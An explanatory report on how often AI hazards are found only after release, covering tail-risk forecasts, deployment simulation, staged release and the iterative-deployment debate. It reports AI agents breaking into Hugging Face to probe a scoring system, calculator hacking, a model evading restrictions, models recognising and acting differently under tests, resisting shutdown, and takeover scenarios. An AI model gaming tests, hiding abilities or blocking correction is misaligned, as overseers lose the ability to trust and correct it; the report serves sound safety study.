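| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 |

The first two probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so asking ten times as many questions divided the exponent by 1.5. The forecast assumes each further tenfold increase will divide it by 1.5 again.

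The main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers had an AI model write 100,000 questions for each substance, made forecasts from test samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst question was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

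Some of the other forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the rest must have been off by roughly 3,000-fold or more on average. But many of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and the predicted and actual probabilities differed by less than two percentage points on average.

Rare failures can become likely when a model has many users. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the total risk could be high even when no single question was particularly dangerous.

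A second experiment looked at the model's own choices, such as whether it would try to avoid being switched off. The researchers asked it multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. Where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, forecasts of the bad answer's highest probability were wrong by an average of 14 percentage points. A model may also behave differently when it has to act rather than pick an answer.

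The method was tested only on questions from the same source as those used to make the forecast, whereas real users may ask about different things and attackers adapt. Developers also have to name a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so the method could have helped with sycophancy only if OpenAI had already thought to test for it.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related calculation. It estimates the fraction of questions with a risk below some threshold, then works out the chance that a larger group will contain at least one question above it. If 99.9% of questions are below the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new questions exceeds it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The paper tests this on 309 questions, each in 25 wordings, using 30% of the wordings to predict the risk for the rest. This is easier than predicting what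 the public will ask, because both groups of wordings came from the same collection.

### Forecasts from real conversations

Developers can also base tests on what users have already asked. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI was reporting results on "production benchmarks" built from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. These benchmarks are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.4 that the error rates do not represent average use.

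Williams and colleagues checked whether these benchmarks could at least predict if forbidden content would become more or less common from one model to the next. They looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of one type of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The benchmarks predicted the direction correctly in 7, about as often as guessing would.

The researchers' alternative, deployment simulation, was right in 12 cases. The researchers took a representative sample of recent conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at how the model had behaved in use.

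Predicting the actual rates was harder. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's estimates for GPT-5.4 with a simple guess that the previous model's rates would not change. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its overall score was no better than the guess. Many rates had barely changed. Of the 11 that had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer for 8.

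The largest error was a roughly twentyfold underestimate of calculator hacking. The researchers calculated that no error would have exceeded about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched the real system perfectly. They have since corrected one of the main mismatches, so later forecasts should be more accurate.

The simulation can also reveal failures that nobody has yet identified. An automated search of the simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, although the researchers only showed this afterwards. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and a search of real conversations found none. A failure slightly below that limit could still occur about 30 times per million replies.

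These results apply to ordinary chat. The sample excluded business customers, programming sessions and conversations with attached files, and the method cannot show how people will use an ability that earlier models lacked. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing a kind of work the main study did not cover.

For programming, the researchers had to imitate the files, websites and other tools that an agent would use, because giving an untested model access to real ones could cause the harm they wanted to predict. They asked another model to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had little information. The error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool use.

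Outside researchers do not have a company's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. That may be accurate enough to identify the most common problems, at least for models similar to OpenAI's.

### When a model recognises a test

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could distinguish the two. They showed complete sessions to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the sessions in each of six sets of conventional tests as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

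The copy was asked directly, but a model in the middle of a task might not consider the question. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

| Type of session | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers how its work is graded or supervised |
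|---|---|---|
| Tests for scheming | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Simulated use | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Real use | 0.018% | 0.12% |

An earlier model, GPT-5, showed the same tendency. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that it showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples and reasoned about grading in 48%. Apollo could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in these tests than it would elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested.

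Suppose a model would mislead users in 1% of real conversations but never does so when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers will see the behaviour in only 0.1% of their conversations and underestimate it tenfold. Running more of the same tests will narrow the margin of error but won't correct this bias. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure would normally put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 in 1,000. Here only the 300 tests the model didn't recognise are informative, so the limit is 1 in 100, and if the model recognised every test, the results would set no limit.

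Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. An AI model can also behave differently when it is tested, without anyone programming it to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Tests can also overstate a hazard. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat a scoring system, so they might not have behaved that way in a task without one. A model that recognises a blackmail scenario as fiction might play along with the plot. Testers therefore cannot apply the same correction factor to every test result.

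*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey, lists several remedies: making tests more like real use, keeping information about tests out of the training data, and directly suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Deployment simulation takes the first approach, and the 5.1% figure suggests that it works for ordinary conversations. It is less useful for rare disasters, which are unlikely to appear in the simulation. If a tester invents a scenario to provoke one, the model may realize it is being tested.

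### What AI incident records would need to include

AI incident databases collect public reports of harm involving AI systems. They could provide a much larger sample than eight hand-picked cases, but a coder can classify an incident only by finding out what the developer had tested. For each one, the coder would need:

- the test plan and results from before release, including any concerns that testers raised
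- the exact version of the model, its standing instructions and its tools
- the date of the first warning and whether it came from a user, an employee, an automated monitor or an outside researcher
- the number of conversations or tasks in which the failure could have occurred

News reports seldom describe how a model was tested before release. The GPT-4o update is easy to classify only because OpenAI described its tests, while the public account of Grok's failure is mostly about the faulty update. To calculate the share of serious failures first found in use, researchers would also need a list of the serious failures that each company fixed before release.

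METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Ideally, outside researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them, according to The Decoder.

The first accounts of the Hugging Face case said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt then spent a total of six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand complete transcripts, and concluded that the agents were more interested in how the scoring worked. Anyone who classified the case from the first accounts would have recorded the wrong motive. OpenAI could remove private information from the published report, but Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where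 they noted it.

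## Choosing which record applies to AI

No industry's record fits AI closely, and the choice of record affects an estimate more than any other input. A reasonable guess, starting from the records for spacecraft software and drugs, is that users will be the first to find about 15% of an AI model's serious hazards, but the evidence is compatible with anything from 3% to 44%. Even that range excludes hazards that would leave people unable to record them and respond.

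### The reference class problem

A reference class is a set of past cases that people use to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. An AI model that gives medical advice belongs to several, because it is software, it affects people's health, and some people will try to misuse it. On one NASA mission, engineers found 3% of the recorded software problems in orbit. On average, about 15% of faults in US software are found after release. For 38 Japanese drugs, 22% of the identified risks emerged after approval. The model resembles all three kinds of product in some ways, and there is no rule for choosing which figure to use.

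Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is most obvious for people who define probability as a frequency, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations have versions of it, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. So an expert who gives a personal estimate without citing any record still has to decide which similarities matter.

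Choosing a narrower class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. For example, if a company has released four chatbots and one turned out to have a serious hazard, the true share among such chatbots could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when applied to many predictions at once, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. AI developers are well placed to make many predictions. Williams and colleagues predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for one OpenAI model and checked their predictions after release. A company that did the same for ten models would have 200 checked predictions and could see which earlier cases had been the best guide. Until developers have a similar record for serious hazards, they have to rely on records from other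 industries.

### Comparing the industries

Seven features affect how many hazards surface late or how much damage they do.

| Feature | Drugs | Aircraft | Cars | Ordinary software | Security flaws | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' understanding of how it works | Partial | Good | Good | Good | Good, but attackers use it in unintended ways | Poor |
| How long a design lasts | Decades | Decades | Years | Weeks to years | Weeks to years | Months |
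| Likeness of tests to use | Moderate | High, except in rare conditions | High, except for wear | Moderate | Low | High for chat, lower for agents |
| Exposure before release | Thousands of patients | A few prototypes | Prototypes | Varies widely | Varies widely | Up to millions of conversations |
| Adversaries | Rare | Rare | Rare | Some | Always | Always |
| Time to correct a known hazard | Often years | Days to months | Often about a year | Hours to months | Days to months | Hours to days if the developer runs the model |
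| Can the harm be undone? | Often not | Rarely | Often not | Usually | Partly, but stolen data stay stolen | Sometimes |

Aircraft are the worst match for AI. Downer attributes their reliability to engineers understanding the parts and keeping most of the design from one model to the next, and AI developers do neither.

Which other industry's record fits AI best depends on the hazard. Security records are the most relevant to attempts to get a model to help with an attack, because the people making them deliberately search for weaknesses. Drug records are a better comparison for harm to vulnerable users, which can build up slowly and affect only some people. Records for ordinary software are a closer match for errors such as an agent deleting the wrong files. A developer could therefore make a separate estimate for each hazard instead of one for the whole model.

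### Why AI tests could miss more

Developers do not know how their models work, which is the main reason to expect more late discoveries. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, once hoped to explain models completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team has moved away from that aim towards research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). A full explanation may still be possible, but developers are releasing models without one.

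Testers can partly make up for this by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about understanding models. Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that a network's individual units, called neurons, were hopelessly tangled. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an early image model made sense to researchers, but 99% to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the design. Cammarata believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models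 with trillions of parameters, but presents the overall theory as a working hypothesis.

If Cammarata is right, developers may eventually be able to read a model much as programmers read code. That would be a big improvement, but it would not eliminate late discoveries. The engineers on the NASA mission could read every line of their software and still found some problems only in orbit.

AI models also have far more uses than most products, such as brakes. Chatbot users can ask for anything, and their requests change. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions could explain some of the variation. Whatever the cause, a test result can go out of date even if nobody retrains the model.

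Developers also replace models quickly. The four OpenAI models in that study came out within about eight months, which leaves little time for rare hazards to appear before the next model arrives. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. As AI does more of the design work, developers could also become less able to decide what to test.

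### Why AI tests could miss less

AI developers can test on a scale that no drug company could afford. They also test exactly what they will release. Every copy of a model is identical, so AI has no equivalent of the manufacturing faults behind 43% of the recall entries in Japan.

Automated testing can find some of the hazards that outsiders used to find. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that would find at least as many jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, after comparing the system with several months of bounties for getting past its filters on biological weapons. A developer that runs such a system before release should leave fewer jailbreaks for outsiders to find. But Anthropic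 had identified this danger in advance, so the result provides little evidence about hazards that nobody has thought of.

The number of tests is also small compared with the amount of use. If people have a billion conversations a day with a model, they will reach 1.3 million, the number in OpenAI's study, in about two minutes, and about 23,000 times that number in the first month. A drug tested on 3,000 patients and then taken by a million has about 330 times as much use after release as before. Rare hazards therefore have more chances to appear in use, relative to testing, with the model than with the drug.

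Monitoring and quick correction, often cited as further advantages, reduce the harm from a late discovery but not the share of hazards discovered late. Good monitoring could even raise that share. Most drug side effects go unreported, so some drug hazards probably never enter the record. An AI company that can search its users' conversations should find more of the hazards its tests missed, so its tests would look worse than a drug company's even if they were equally good.

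### A worked estimate

An estimate should state its assumptions clearly enough for a reader to change them. This one has four steps:

1. **Choose the measure.** This estimate is of the field-discovery share, the most useful measure for a release decision.
2. **Take a range from two classes.** The NASA mission gives 3%, and the Japanese drugs give 22%. Spacecraft software resembles a model because engineers can test an exact copy. Drugs resemble it because nobody can predict all their effects from the design. For every 100 hazards found before release, these shares imply about 3.1 and 28.2 found later.
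3. **Adjust for poor understanding.** In Japan, drugs with a new mechanism faced 1.8 to 2.8 times as many safety actions over unlisted reactions as other drugs. Applying the lower factor to 3.1 gives 5.6 late discoveries per 100 early ones, a share of 5%. Applying the higher factor to 28.2 gives 79, a share of 44%.
4. **Adjust for cheap testing.** Assume that large simulations catch between none and half of the hazards that would otherwise surface late. The range becomes 3% to 44%.

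The middle values for the three assumptions are a starting share of 10%, a factor of 2.3 and a quarter of late hazards caught. Together they give an estimate of 15%. The table shows how the estimate changes when one assumption changes and the other two stay at their middle values.

| Assumption | Range tried | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share from the reference class | 3% to 22% | 5% to 30% |
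| Increase in late discoveries from poor understanding | 1.8 to 2.8 times | 13% to 18% |
| Late hazards that simulations catch | Half to none | 10% to 20% |

The choice of class affects the estimate most, but the range used for the effect of poor understanding may be too narrow, because it comes from drugs whose mechanisms were new rather than unknown. If poor understanding multiplied late discoveries by ten, the middle estimate would rise from 15% to 39%.

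The assumption about simulations is mostly judgement. The best evidence for it is a single case, in which an automated search would have found calculator hacking before release. Even a search that finds only one hazard in 20 will sometimes find the one researchers happen to check.

The two starting figures also depend on how long people looked. The NASA records cover ten years and the Japanese ones eight. If a developer retires a model after one year, users may never find some of its hazards, although the next model could inherit them.

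A developer can use the share of serious hazards first found in use to estimate how many its users will find. If it found and fixed 20 serious hazards before release, a share of 15% means that users will find three or four more. At 3% they would probably find one or none, and at 44% about 16. These numbers are more useful for planning than the percentage because they show how many emergencies the company should be ready to handle.

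### What a clean test means for a release decision

To estimate how often a hazard will cause harm, a developer needs a failure rate and the amount of use, which the share does not provide. If a model completes 100,000 test conversations without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 100,000, by the rule of three. At a billion conversations a day, that result is still consistent with up to 30,000 failures a day.

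The true number could be zero, and the developer may have other reasons to think it is low. But the test alone cannot rule out a daily total that most people would find unacceptable.

Forecasts from test results cover only a limited amount of use. Jones and colleagues' method predicts results for up to 1,000 times as many questions as a developer has tested. With 100,000 tested questions, it could cover 100 million, which is less than two and a half hours of use at a billion a day. Simulations can also miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it, while users would meet it 100 times a day.

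Williams and colleagues suggest simulating more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the unbalanced sample. If dangerous failures happened only in one easily recognised type of conversation that made up a thousandth of all use, testing a million of those would be as informative as testing a billion chosen at random from all use. The developer must know which conversations to choose, so this works better for known hazards than for novel ones.

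### What staged release adds

In a staged release, a developer gives a product to a small group first and expands access only if nothing goes wrong. The table covers the case where the example model goes through two ten-day stages before its full release and no failure appears.

| Stage | Conversations | Upper limit on the failure rate | Daily failures this allows after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
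| Tests before release | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Small group, 1 million conversations a day | 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 1% of normal use, 10 million a day | 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |

Twenty days of use by a small group lower the upper limit on the failure rate a thousandfold, and also reduce the damage if the model is dangerous. At a true failure rate of 3 in 100,000, an immediate full release would cause about 30,000 failures on the first day. The small group would experience about 30, which should be plenty for the developer to notice the problem and stop.

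These benefits depend on somebody noticing the failures. If monitors recognise only one in ten, each limit in the lower two rows is ten times too optimistic. The small group may also be unrepresentative. Trusted business customers are unlikely to include many teenagers in crisis or criminals looking for help, and a patient attacker could wait for the full release. A harm that takes six months to develop won't appear in 20 days, however many people take part.

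OpenAI argues for starting with limited use by citing its long-running model, which evaded its restrictions when only employees were using it. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on tests based on real incidents also made it behave more safely in use, and had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since restoring access. That is encouraging, but a few weeks of limited use can reveal only fairly common problems.

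### The dispute over learning from release

OpenAI calls its broader policy iterative deployment: releasing a series of gradually more capable models and learning from how people use each one. The company was more cautious with GPT-2, an early language model, which it initially withheld over concerns about malicious use. At the time, it expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, earlier models would be useful mainly as practice in being careful.

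In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it now expects AI to develop in a series of steps, with each step helping to guide the next. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because real use reveals threats that theory would miss and gives society time to adapt. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones. If a future model's risks outweighed its benefits, the company might restrict it to trusted users or release only the tools and technologies the model had invented.

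Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that this statement puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. In his view, it subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). In the example of 100,000 clean tests, the developer has no evidence of danger. It could therefore release the model under a rule that required such evidence to stop a release, but not under one that required evidence of safety, because the same result is compatible with 30,000 failures a day.

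A deeper objection is that some failures would leave nobody able to try again. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) compares building superintelligent AI with launching a space probe. NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to receive software updates by radio after it reached Mars. In 1982, an update meant to help the lander's battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. By analogy, a company that relies on switching off or retraining a faulty model has no remedy if the fault makes the model block those steps.

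Yudkowsky's second example concerns tests that differ from use. NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked and built up over 11 months in zero gravity. Engineers could not have reproduced those conditions exactly on Earth. They had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics far better than anyone understands an AI model.

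Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, gives a more precise account of when there would be no second attempt. The critical moment comes when AI systems could first disempower humanity if they tried. Before then, people are safe because the systems are not powerful enough. Afterwards, they are safe only if the systems do not choose to do it. Carlsmith considers several ways to reach that point:

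- One system could take over alone. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep any single system from becoming this powerful.
- Several systems could take over by working together. This would be harder to prevent, because people may need some powerful systems to keep others in check.
- Many systems could seek power separately. If they did so over a long period, people would have time to notice the early cases and respond, but they might not if it all happened at once.

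Carlsmith also points out that people can learn from non-catastrophic failures, such as catching a system in an unsuccessful attempt to take over. People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar but less dangerous situations. So the disagreement is about whether practice with weaker AI is similar enough to dealing with stronger AI.

One plausible argument for learning by experiment is that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to study the problem. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter quotes the researcher Sam Marks suggesting this. Other commenters reply that Yudkowsky denied only that people would learn enough. Another points out that the attacker in a war also has only one chance and often wins, so having a single attempt does not by itself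 make failure likely.

The risk depends heavily on whether lessons carry over from one model to the next. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company releases ten models and the first has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe.

| How the risk changes with each new model | Chance of a catastrophe over ten releases |
|---|---|
| Falls by half | 2% |
| Falls by a tenth | 6% |
| Stays the same | 10% |
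| Grows by half | 73% |

Lessons from earlier models reduce the risk, but greater capability increases it. Historical analogies cannot show which effect is larger. A good record with the first few models cannot show this either, because even in the worst row of the table, the chance of getting through the first four releases safely is 92%.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) adds that trial and error works only on problems people can see. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages. The programmers stop their code from reporting errors, so the program fails silently. Training a model on human approval could have a similar effect, removing the faults that people notice and leaving the rest. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Laboratory tests did not reveal the damage it did to people, because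 that became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

OpenAI's staged approach suits hazards that appear quickly and do limited damage, as most of the AI failures described earlier did. It offers little protection against hazards that stay hidden or disable the means of correcting them. For each serious hazard, a developer should therefore ask whether anyone would notice a failure in the first stage and whether it could still be corrected. If either answer is no, a successful first stage is not a good reason to expand access.

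### Hazards that would leave no record

All the industry figures come from hazards that society survived. Faulty drugs, aircraft and cars have killed many people, but investigators were always left to count the deaths and work out the cause. The 15% estimate has the same limitation, because if a hazard first found in use killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that extreme risks can look smaller than they are because only survivors can study the record. The paper mostly discusses natural disasters, such as enormous volcanic eruptions. Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of such an eruption in a certain period, and a 10% chance that their people survive one. About 500 planets have no eruption, and 50 have one and survive. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption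 in their past. People who used that figure would underestimate the true risk by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive an eruption, no surviving planet would have one in its records, whatever the real risk.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that survivorship biases the historical record in this way. Adding 1,000 planets where eruptions never happen shows how he could be right. People who find no eruption in their past could be on one of these safe planets or on one of the 500 dangerous planets that happened not to have one, so the chance that their planet is dangerous is one in three. The chance would be the same if everyone always survived eruptions, so the missing planets make no difference to what people should conclude from a clean record. This reasoning treats people's existence as evidence that their planet is safe, and philosophers disagree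 about whether it is evidence.

For AI, the short record is a more pressing problem than survivorship bias. Even if there were no such bias, four years without a catastrophe, taken alone, would be compatible with a risk as high as 53% a year. A century of experience with drugs or cars does not help much, because those products could not have caused a catastrophe on that scale.

Better evidence has to come from outside the record of past disasters. Astronomers now estimate the danger from asteroids more by searching the sky than by counting old craters. AI developers can similarly test whether a model has the abilities it would need to cause an irreversible catastrophe, such as escaping its developer's control and copying itself to other computers. Developers can run these tests before any disaster occurs, though a model might hide an ability during them.
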